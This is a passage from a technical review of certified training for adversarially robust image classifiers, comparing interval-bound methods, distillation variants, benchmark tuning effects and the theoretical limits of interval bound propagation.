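Suppose the features are the two hidden neurons of the running example, and the teacher outputs 1 for both. At the attacked point (0.5, 0) the student outputs 0.5 for both, and the IBP bounds on each are 0 and 2. With α = 0.2, each feature gets the range 0.4 to 0.8. The lower end is further from the teacher's 1, so each feature adds 0.36 to the penalty, for a total of 0.72. The total would be 0.5 with only the attack and 2 with only IBP, while the true worst case in the ball is 1. The lower ends also connect the penalty to the main loss, because 0.4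 + 0.4 − 0.8 is the margin of 0.0 that CC-IBP computed above.

De Palma built matching versions for the other losses. The table uses the same format as the previous one.

| Loss with distillation | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| MTL-Dist | 81.69 / 64.09 | 54.86 / 34.95 | 43.85 / 27.26 |
| SABR-Dist | 81.22 / 64.33 | 53.14 / 35.11 | 43.92 / 27.31 |
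| IBP-R-Dist | 80.96 / 61.74 | – | 44.19 / 27.02 |

At the two smaller radii, adding a teacher raises certified accuracy by roughly one point and standard accuracy by two or three, regardless of the loss used with it. At 8/255, it raises standard accuracy by at most about one point, and any change in certified accuracy is within the noise. De Palma attributes this to the teacher and student being too different at that radius. The teacher's standard accuracy is 23 points above the student's at 8/255, compared with less than seven at 2/255.

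Training the teacher takes little time on CIFAR-10 but makes the whole procedure almost 70% longer on TinyImageNet. The students are also slower to verify. De Palma estimated that verification for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 30 hours for the CC-Dist network and 20 for the CC-IBP network.

### Copying the teacher's probabilities

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, used the teacher differently. Their method, AD-CERT, takes MTL-IBP and replaces the attack loss:

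L = (1 − α) · KL(teacher at x, student at x*) + α · L(IBP).

x is the original image and x* is the attacked one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are equal and grows the more they differ. The student is trained to give the same probabilities on the attacked image as the teacher gives on the original. The IBP term does not depend on the teacher.

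Minimising this divergence has the same effect as ordinary adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. With a plain label, cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow, whereas with a teacher the best margin between two classes is finite and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.7 and the other two classes 0.2 and 0.1, the best margins are log 3.5 = 1.25 and log 7 = 1.95. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

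In AD-CERT, α works much as it does in expressive losses, although AD-CERT is not strictly expressive because it doesn't equal the attack loss at α = 0. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried eight values of α between 0.0005 and 0.05. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose up to a point and then dropped steeply.

Matching the teacher on attacked pictures matters for the student's robustness. Without any IBP term, a student that matched the teacher only on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures kept its standard accuracy but lost most of its robustness. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with 72.41% for the teacher and 73.62% for a student that matched the teacher on attacked pictures.

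### What makes a good teacher

Both groups tried an ordinary teacher, meaning one trained without attacks. In De Palma's test on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ordinary teacher's student had a certified accuracy of 62.52%, compared with 64.60% for the robust teacher's student and 63.50% for CC-IBP with no teacher. The two students had nearly the same standard accuracy (81.48% and 81.55%). So an ordinary teacher can pass on its accuracy, but it makes the student harder to certify than training without a teacher does. These are single runs, and the weight β was also smaller for the ordinary teacher.

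The effect was weaker for AD-CERT at 8/255. Melis and colleagues report 35.37% with the ordinary teacher and 35.85% with the robust one. MTL-IBP, which is AD-CERT without a teacher, averaged 35.05% over three runs in their tests, but the runs varied by almost a point, so it's hard to say whether the ordinary teacher helped.

Distillation works better when the teacher network receives the clean image, even if the student does not. Giving the teacher the attacked image instead lowered AD-CERT from 35.85% to 35.03% at 8/255, and CC-Dist from 64.60% to 64.15% at 2/255. De Palma suspects that the clean image's features are better for the student to learn from.

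A more accurate teacher doesn't always produce a better student. On TinyImageNet, De Palma replaced the CNN7 teacher with a PreActResNet18, a residual network that had higher standard accuracy (50.90% rather than 47.18%) and was more robust to attacks. The student's certified accuracy fell from 27.40% to 26.09%. He had trained the residual teacher for only 30 epochs, compared with 100 for the CNN7, and hopes that longer training would help.

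### Features or probabilities?

CC-Dist trains the student to copy the teacher's features, whereas AD-CERT uses the teacher's outputs. De Palma tried copying outputs instead of features and got 63.65% certified accuracy at 2/255, about a point less than CC-Dist. But this did not test AD-CERT, because his version applied the teacher's outputs to the CC-IBP mixture of attack and IBP margins, while AD-CERT applies them only to the attack.

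Melis and colleagues compared the methods using one software library (CTBENCH, by Mao and colleagues), one verifier and one teacher per setting. They included RSLAD-CERT, a variant of AD-CERT in which the student also matches the teacher on the unaltered picture. Each cell gives standard accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack and certified accuracy, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
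|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 68.38 / 65.20 | 53.49 / 36.46 / 35.60 | 41.38 / 30.68 / 27.68 |
| RSLAD-CERT | 79.87 / 68.27 / 64.36 | 53.95 / 36.50 / 35.19 | 41.39 / 30.90 / 27.14 |
| CC-Dist | 81.04 / 69.97 / 59.80 | 54.32 / 35.69 / 34.55 | 43.79 / 32.66 / 23.57 |

In this comparison, AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist's. But De Palma reports an average of 64.43% for CC-Dist in that setting, which would reduce the gap to less than one point. CC-Dist also scores about four points lower on TinyImageNet in this comparison than in De Palma's paper.

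Melis and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that CC-Dist uses IBP bounds in both the distillation penalty and the CC-IBP loss, which may constrain the network too much. The second is that they didn't tune CC-Dist or its teacher, but reused the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. Two of those settings, α and the penalty on large weights, happen to match De Palma's, so Melis and colleagues regard the teacher as the main remaining difference.

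The first explanation, too much pressure from IBP, fits the results poorly, because such pressure normally lowers standard accuracy and makes a network easier to verify. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, CC-Dist has the highest standard accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy falls short. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, its certified accuracy is ten points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with three points for AD-CERT, which suggests too little pressure instead. De Palma had seen a similar pattern at this radius when he raised β. Standard accuracy and robustness to attacks kept improving, while certified accuracy peaked and then fell. The weight he chose may be too high for a different teacher and training set-up.

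The choice of teacher probably doesn't fully explain the discrepancy either. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues tried four teachers, and CC-Dist's certified accuracy ranged only from 33.75% to 34.81%. AD-CERT scored 0.8 to 1.5 points higher with each teacher. Nobody has repeated this at 2/255, where the discrepancy is largest. The two papers also used different verifiers and time limits, and handled batch normalisation differently. Running CC-Dist in the common set-up with several values of α and β would show how much of the gap is due to tuning.

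Tuning affects AD-CERT's lead as well. Its certified accuracy of 27.68% on TinyImageNet is slightly below the 27.88% of De Palma's best-known CC-Dist run. Melis and colleagues raised AD-CERT's figure to 28.19% by giving the robust part of the loss more weight relative to the loss on unaltered pictures, but standard accuracy fell from 41.38% to 40.06%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.8 points higher than CC-Dist's and its standard accuracy is 2.4 points lower, based on the figures in each method's own paper.

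## How much has certified accuracy improved?

Published scores are hard to compare because each group used its own code, tuned its own method most carefully and often copied the scores of older methods from earlier papers. To remove these differences, Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH, a library and benchmark that runs the main methods in the same code. Melis and colleagues built AD-CERT on this library, and De Palma tested CC-Dist on the same images and the same type of network, CNN7. Each cell below gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent, from a single run.

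| Method | Scores from | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBENCH | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | CTBENCH | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | CTBENCH | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | CTBENCH | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | CTBENCH | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
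| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

From IBP to AD-CERT, certified accuracy rose by 9.1 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and by 8.4 points on TinyImageNet, but by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Nearly all of this improvement came before 2024. AD-CERT is less than a point ahead of MTL-IBP, from 2023, in every column. Standard accuracy kept rising for longer, especially on TinyImageNet, where CC-Dist is almost eight points ahead of MTL-IBP.

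The IBP row is a re-tuned baseline. Measured from the networks that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2018, which certified 50.02% and 32.04% on CIFAR-10, the gains are 15.1 points at 2/255 and 3.8 points at 8/255. On ImageNet64, certified accuracy has more than doubled, from 6.13% in 2018 to an average of 14.12% for CC-Dist, although the older network had only IBP as its verifier. (The 5.6% given earlier for CC-Dist covers only the first 500 test images.)

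### What CTBENCH changed

CTBENCH includes six methods of certified training, the five in the table and CROWN-IBP, and two of adversarial training. They share one loss,

(1 − w) · ordinary loss + w · robust loss + penalties,

and differ only in the robust loss. Mao and colleagues tuned w, the penalty on large weights and each method's own settings. They then certified every network with MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

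CTBENCH also corrected two faults in how earlier code computed batch normalisation averages. Some code split large batches into parts and used each part's averages, which are less reliable. Other code ran the attack with averages accumulated over earlier batches but computed the ordinary loss with the current batch's averages, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. CTBENCH uses the current batch's averages throughout, which makes it possible to mix the two losses by setting w below 1. At small radii, this could improve standard and certified accuracy by a large margin.

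Networks trained with published settings often fitted the training images much better than new ones. Mao and colleagues adjusted the penalty on large weights until the networks fitted both about equally well. For IBP on TinyImageNet, adding this penalty raised certified accuracy from 19.04% to 19.82%.

In most settings, the older methods did better in CTBENCH than in the papers that introduced them. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP's published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The new code gave 93.18% with the same training settings and 93.80% after further tuning, so tuning accounted for 0.62 of the 0.70-point gain. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of the code and the tuning can't generally be separated, because the corrected code allows training settings that the old code didn't.

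A stronger verifier also contributed to the improvement. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the published certified accuracy for IBP training was 52.85%, verified with IBP. The CTBENCH network reaches 54.22% with the same verifier and 55.99% with MN-BaB, so the stronger verifier accounts for more than half of the gain.

MTL-IBP depends on a strong verifier even more than TAPS did in the earlier tests. The MTL-IBP network in the table has a certified accuracy of 64.41% when verified with MN-BaB, but 0.62% with IBP. With CROWN-IBP it reaches 23.31%, less than half the plain IBP network's 54.57%.

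The choice among strong verifiers seems to matter little. MN-BaB and OVAL gave different results on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. De Palma used OVAL, so the choice of verifier is unlikely to explain much of the difference between CTBENCH's scores and De Palma's.

### Differences within the noise

Retraining the same method with a different random seed changes its certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues ran each experiment with three seeds. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the averages and standard deviations of certified accuracy were as follows.

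| Method | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|
| IBP | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| SABR | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| TAPS | 34.89 ± 0.40 |
| STAPS | 35.32 ± 0.25 |
| MTL-IBP | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

The averages are all within half a point of one another, so three runs per method are too few to rank them. AD-CERT's 35.84% is higher than all of them, but a second test by Melis and colleagues gave 35.60%. At 2/255, the progress since IBP is far larger than the noise. IBP averaged 55.32% and MTL-IBP 64.00%, with standard deviations of 0.68 and 0.37.

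The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At 2/255, all six certified networks in CTBENCH yielded a certificate for 4,311 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and none did for 2,350. If the networks had failed independently, all six would have failed on only about 35 images. At 8/255, all six failed on 5,206 images, compared with an expected 766. Choosing the best network for each image would therefore give a certified accuracy of only 76.5% at 2/255 and 47.9% at 8/255. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder to certify, and that training on easier images first might help.

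### One method, five scores

SABR's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet shows how much can depend on tuning.

| Who trained SABR | Standard | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2022 | 28.85 | 20.46 |
| Mao and colleagues, CTBENCH | 30.58 | 20.96 |
| De Palma and colleagues, 2023 | – | 25.85 |
| De Palma, 2026 (average of four runs) | 41.13 | 26.46 |
| Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | 40.61 | 28.86 |

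The first and last scores differ by 8.4 points, as much as the whole gain from IBP to AD-CERT in the first table.

CTBENCH's own search for SABR settings was too narrow on TinyImageNet. Mao and colleagues mostly kept SABR's published subselection ratio λ, which sets the size of the small box, and increased it if many images withstood attacks but could not be certified. This rule can only move SABR towards IBP, but TinyImageNet required a smaller λ. With λ = 0.4, their network withstood attacks on 21.16% of the images and had certificates for 20.96%. Because the verifier certified nearly all the images that withstood attacks, a smaller box could have made the network more accurate without much risk to certification. De Palma's SABR networks had a gap of 3.3 points between these two measures and did better on both.

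In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP beat SABR by almost seven points on TinyImageNet, but it had a more suitable setting, so the lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. In De Palma's tests, the two were only 0.1 points apart.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Most methods can trade some standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so comparing one pair of scores per method can mislead, even after careful tuning. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one, and the networks that no other dominates form the front. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP network has 79.87% standard and 64.54% certified accuracy. It dominates CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, with 78.82% and 64.41%, but not their own SABR network, with 81.96% and 64.11%, which is better for someone who cares more about standard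 accuracy.

They searched for the front of each method as follows.

1. Define a wide range of settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the strength of the attack, and the method's own parameters, such as λ or α.
2. Train a CNN7 with one combination of settings. Measure its standard accuracy, and estimate its certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN, which are much faster than branch and bound.
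3. Fit a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. Use it to choose the combination expected to extend the front most, and repeat for 100 trials.
4. Run the whole search three times with different seeds, for 300 trials per benchmark, and merge the three fronts.
5. Certify the networks on the merged front with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. If the front has more than five networks, group those with nearly identical scores and certify one from each group.

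The search excluded extreme trade-offs. At 2/255, for example, a network had to reach at least 60% standard and 40% certified accuracy.

The estimate in step 2 is the weak point. Among networks on the front, the ranking from CROWN correlated fairly well with the final ranking (0.76 on average), but the correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 0.39 for SABR on TinyImageNet. Certificates for these methods often depend on branch and bound, so the search may have missed some of their best networks.

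Kaulen and colleagues list two networks from each method's front next to older published results. The table shows the network of the two with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
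| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP have points on the combined Pareto front of all four methods. SABR tends to do better where standard accuracy is high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high, though the difference is small at 2/255.

At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the joint front. According to Kaulen and colleagues, IBP and CROWN-IBP are strongest where standard accuracy is high. The few networks they list don't show this pattern, since a SABR network has higher standard and certified accuracy (56.06% and 34.26%) than a CROWN-IBP network (55.11% and 33.77%). Other networks on the fronts may reverse the order, but the differences are small either way.

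With better tuning alone, IBP also roughly matched SABR's published result at 8/255. The published SABR network had 52.38% standard and 35.13% certified accuracy, and an IBP network from the new search reached 52.59% and 35.09%.

### Are the gains smaller than claimed?

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent advances are "far less pronounced than suggested in prior work", especially at larger radii. Readers can check this by comparing MTL-IBP's lead over IBP, in points of certified accuracy, across the three sets of scores.

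| Images and radius | Original papers | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.2 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

The small lead over IBP disappears at the larger radii once both methods are well tuned. On MNIST at 0.3, the tuned IBP network certified 94.00% of the images, about the same as AD-CERT's 93.98%. Most of the lead remains at the smaller radii, and on TinyImageNet it grows. Kaulen and colleagues note that the improvement at small radii is larger than earlier work had assumed, particularly in standard accuracy.

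Tuning shrinks the gain at 2/255 much more when CROWN-IBP is the baseline. MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP by 9.3 points in the original papers, but by only 3.6 after tuning. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, thus comes fairly close to the newer methods at this radius, although it remains far behind on TinyImageNet.

The better IBP and CROWN-IBP networks spent more of their training on the ordinary loss. Later authors had largely dropped the gradual transition from this loss to the certified one as unnecessary. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, the most important changes were a smaller α and larger radii in training. Kaulen and colleagues also retrained older networks with the published settings and got similar or slightly lower scores, so the gains don't come from their software.

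A full search isn't always necessary. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, varying only α and keeping the other settings published by De Palma and colleagues worked about as well as the full search at 8/255, and somewhat worse in places at 2/255. This shortcut requires someone to have already found good values for the other settings.

The search also changes how the 2026 methods rank. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and almost the same standard accuracy. The tuned SABR network beats AD-CERT on both measures. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT still has about half a point more certified accuracy than the best tuned network at each radius, though SortNet remains well ahead of both at 8/255.

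A teacher can still help. De Palma's comparisons with and without a teacher used the same code, and the teacher added about one point of certified accuracy at the small radii. Running AD-CERT and CC-Dist through the same 300 trials would show whether they keep that advantage over well-tuned competing methods.

### Tuning on the test images

A more basic problem with all these scores is that researchers usually tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results, so some of the winning settings' advantage is luck that wouldn't carry over to new images. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main experiments to keep their results comparable, but they call it "clearly problematic" and tested its effect.

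For CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the training images, repeated the search using those images to choose the settings, and then measured the chosen networks on the test images. The networks chosen on the test images dominated these networks for every method at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. Some of the drop could instead come from training on only four fifths of the data.

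Random variation between training runs adds to the problem. Each trial trained only one network, so a lucky run could put mediocre settings on the Pareto front. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, some of the averages dominated others, which can't happen on a true Pareto front. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and they treat only larger differences as meaningful. IBP's 35.35% and AD-CERT's 35.84% at 8/255 differ by 0.49 points, so they are not clearly different by that standard.

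Such scores also have sampling error because the test set is finite. For a network with a true certified accuracy of 35%, the standard error on 10,000 images is about 0.48 percentage points. Comparing two networks on the same images removes part of this error from the difference between their scores, because the networks tend to fail on the same images. Each score still has the full error as an estimate of certified accuracy on new images.

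Tuning on the test set probably distorts the absolute scores more than the large differences between methods, because methods given the same number of trials benefit from a similar amount of luck. The gains of eight or nine points over IBP at small radii are too large to come from this luck. It could account for the leads of less than a point among the newest methods, especially when some were tuned for longer than others.

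Careful evaluation also requires a lot of computation. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, certification at 2/255 took 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours for the SABR networks. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut these times to 208 and 227 hours without changing the fronts. Kaulen and colleagues therefore recommend designing methods for fast verification instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

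### The gap to adversarial training

The most accurate certified networks still fall short of adversarially trained ones. The table compares AD-CERT with EDAC, the stronger of the two adversarial methods in CTBENCH. Both used CNN7 and were tested with AutoAttack. All figures are percentages.

| Images and radius | Standard, EDAC | Standard, AD-CERT | Under attack, EDAC | Under attack, AD-CERT | Certified, AD-CERT |
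|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.18 | 79.21 | 72.42 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 78.95 | 53.69 | 42.48 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.79 | 40.06 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The largest gap is in standard accuracy at 8/255, where AD-CERT is 25 points behind. It is 10 points behind at 2/255 and about 7 on TinyImageNet. CC-Dist narrows the gap to 3 points on TinyImageNet and just under 8 at 2/255, but it still trails by almost 24 at 8/255. For comparison, a CNN7 trained without attacks reaches 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

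AD-CERT's certified accuracy is five to seven points below EDAC's accuracy under attack. Part of this difference is because AD-CERT withstands fewer attacks, and the rest is because the verifier can't certify every image on which the attacks fail. These two parts are 4.0 and 3.3 points at 2/255, and 5.8 and 0.9 points at 8/255, where even a perfect verifier would recover little of the difference. The true gap in robustness may be smaller, because a stronger attack could lower EDAC's score.

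Mao and colleagues note that networks from certified training sometimes withstand attacks better than PGD-trained ones. At 8/255, their SABR network had 36.11% accuracy under attack and their PGD network 35.93%. But their PGD network was a weak baseline, since De Palma's PGD-trained CNN7 reached 41.62% at the same radius. Adversarial training scores therefore also depend on how carefully the training is tuned.

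On MNIST, certified training now nearly matches adversarial training. At a radius of 0.1, AD-CERT has 99.25% standard and 98.53% certified accuracy, while PGD training has 99.47% standard accuracy and 98.97% under attack. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues comes within 2.5 points of EDAC's accuracy under attack, but its standard accuracy is still seven points lower.

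## Why does certifiability cost accuracy, and why did gains stop at larger radii?

Training on interval bounds changes a network's weights until the bounds are nearly exact. This makes certification easy, but few networks have nearly exact bounds, and those that do tend to be less accurate. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced propagation tightness to measure how close the bounds are to exact.

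### Measuring how much IBP loses

Take two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and no ReLU between them. If every input can move by ε, the outputs have the following half-widths:

smallest possible box: |W₂W₁| ε

IBP box: |W₂| |W₁| ε

Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values gives the smallest box, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so nothing cancels. The propagation tightness τ is the half-width of the smallest box divided by the half-width of the IBP box.

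The two-neuron network from the earlier sections is linear throughout its ball of radius 0.5. The rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1), so W₂W₁ = (2, 0) and |W₂||W₁| = (2, 2). The entries sum to 2 and 4, which gives the same ratio of 0.5 as the earlier comparison of widths.

Here x₂ reaches the margin along two paths, one through each hidden neuron, with weights +1 and −1. Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact on every input box if and only if, for each pair of input and output, all nonzero-weight paths between them have the same sign.

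This is a severe restriction. In a network with no zero weights, any two outputs must either move in the same direction as each other for every input, or move in opposite directions for every input. For example, if raising input A raises both outputs, and raising input B raises the first, then raising B must also raise the second. In a d × d product matrix, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, or 19 out of 100 for ten inputs and ten outputs.

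A network can also meet the condition by setting weights to zero. IBP training did this when it reduced a, the weight on x₂, and the sparse filters that Gowal and colleagues found may have the same cause. A ReLU network has somewhat more freedom than a linear one, because different pictures activate different neurons and only the paths through active neurons count.

### Tightness before and after training

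Random weights give very loose bounds. A sum of n random products with mixed signs grows in proportion to √n, but the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to n. For two linear layers with n hidden neurons between them, τ is therefore about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for 500 hidden neurons. It falls exponentially with depth, to at most about 0.0002 for six linear layers with 500 neurons in each hidden layer. The smaller initial weights of Shi and colleagues don't change τ, because they shrink both boxes by the same factor.

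IBP training raises τ. Mao and colleagues proved this for linear networks under fairly strong assumptions, including that τ is the same for every input-output pair. For ReLU networks they measured a local τ, which keeps every neuron in the phase it has on the original image. On a small MNIST network, this local τ differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05. It may be less accurate for large adversarially trained networks, where many more neurons change phase within the ball.

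They then trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radii from almost zero to 0.05, or about 13/255. With IBP and SABR, τ rose with the radius until it reached 0.98. With PGD training, τ barely changed. At radii up to about 1.3/255, the extra tightness lowered both standard and certified accuracy. At radii from about 2.6/255, it still lowered standard accuracy but raised certified accuracy.

The next table compares methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10. It gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. The results for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

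| Method | τ, 2/255 | Accuracies, 2/255 | τ, 8/255 | Accuracies, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

At both radii, standard accuracy falls as tightness rises. How certified accuracy varies with tightness depends on the radius. The two methods with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 have a tightness below 0.04, while the two best at 8/255 have a tightness of 0.95 or more.

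SABR moves from one end of the scale to the other because the small box it passes through the network grows. Mao and colleagues varied the perturbation radius ε and the subselection ratio λ separately and found that tightness depended mostly on their product, which is the box's half-width. With the original SABR settings, the box was 28 times as wide at ε = 8/255 as at ε = 2/255.

### Why small radii leave more room for attacks

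IBP can certify a picture only if its half-width for the margin is smaller than the margin at the unaltered picture. As long as the network is linear on the ball, the IBP half-width is the true half-width divided by τ, so certification requires

τ > true half-width / margin at the picture.

In the two-neuron network, the margin at the centre is 1.2 and the true half-width is 2ε. When x₂ has an adjustable weight a, τ equals 1/(1 + a). The table shows how much of its response to x₂ the network can keep.

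| ε | True lowest margin | τ must exceed | a must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

The network is robust in every row for any a between 0 and 1. But as the radius grows, IBP can certify the network only if it responds less and less to x₂.

A stronger verifier can work with looser intervals, and verification is also easier at small radii. Few ReLUs change phase within a small ball, so branch and bound has few cases to split. Training can then rely mostly on attacks and leave the rest to the verifier. In a large ball, many more ReLUs can change phase, so training has to keep them stable. This is why CC-IBP needs a much larger weight on the interval bounds at 8/255 than at 2/255.

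Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in the CTBENCH networks. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, methods with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the large radii, tightness and certified accuracy had no clear relation, and networks with similar tightness could have very different certified accuracies.

### Width and depth

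A larger network might compensate for the restrictions IBP imposes. In the tightness study, Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers. Beyond that, tightness rose again, which suggests that IBP restricted the deeper networks more. Widening CNN7 up to 16-fold kept helping, but by less and less.

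Certified training needs wide networks partly because boxes don't compress well. Suppose that the pictures in a dataset vary in only k directions. A linear layer with k neurons can then store every picture without loss, and a second layer can restore it. But for k = 100 and a much larger number of pixels, the theorem of Mao and colleagues implies that IBP widens a box around the picture about 64-fold over these two layers. Even the smallest box that contains the true outputs is about eight times as wide as the original.

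However, extra width barely changes certified accuracy at the larger radius, 8/255. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised SABR's from 34.12% to 34.95% but lowered IBP's from 34.17% to 33.98%. Both changes are close to the variation between training runs.

### Accurate networks with nearly exact intervals exist

Nothing in principle prevents a network from being both accurate and easy to certify with IBP. Consider the function that leaves x unchanged between 0 and 1 and cuts it off outside that range. Two networks that compute it are

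ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, the true output lies between 0 and 1. IBP gives −1 to 2 for the first network because it treats the two neurons as independent, although both depend on x. For the second network it gives exactly 0 to 1, because the inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one cuts off everything above 1.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, used this trick to prove a general theorem. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box in the region. The proof constructs such a network.

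1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is the sum of its slices.
2. Lay a fine grid over the input region. For each slice, cover the places where f lies above it with "bumps", small networks that output 1 on a block of the grid and drop to 0 just outside it.
3. Add up the bumps of each slice and cut off the sum at 1, so that IBP can never be wrong about a slice by more than the slice's height.
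4. Add up the slices. On any box, IBP is certain about all but at most four of them, two near the minimum of f and two near the maximum.

So for any network a complete verifier can certify, there is another network with about the same accuracy that IBP alone can certify. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to a wider class of activation functions.

The theorem doesn't say how to find such a network by training, or how large it has to be. The construction itself is far too large to use on images. On CIFAR-10, a grid with only two points for each of the 3,072 pixel values would have about 10^925 points. Smaller networks may well exist, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) point out in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that converting an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard.

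### Three points that IBP can't fully certify

Mirman and colleagues also proved a result that seems to contradict this theorem. They placed three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, and labelled them negative, positive and negative. Adjacent points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be robust at every radius below 1, and a network with one hidden layer is enough. Yet no ReLU network of any size or shape lets IBP certify all three points at every radius below 1.

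Suppose one did. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. The paper's central theorem is that when a network gives the same output at two inputs, IBP's bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. Here the bounds for such an interval would include 0, so IBP couldn't certify the middle point at a radius that covers the interval, which contradicts the assumption.

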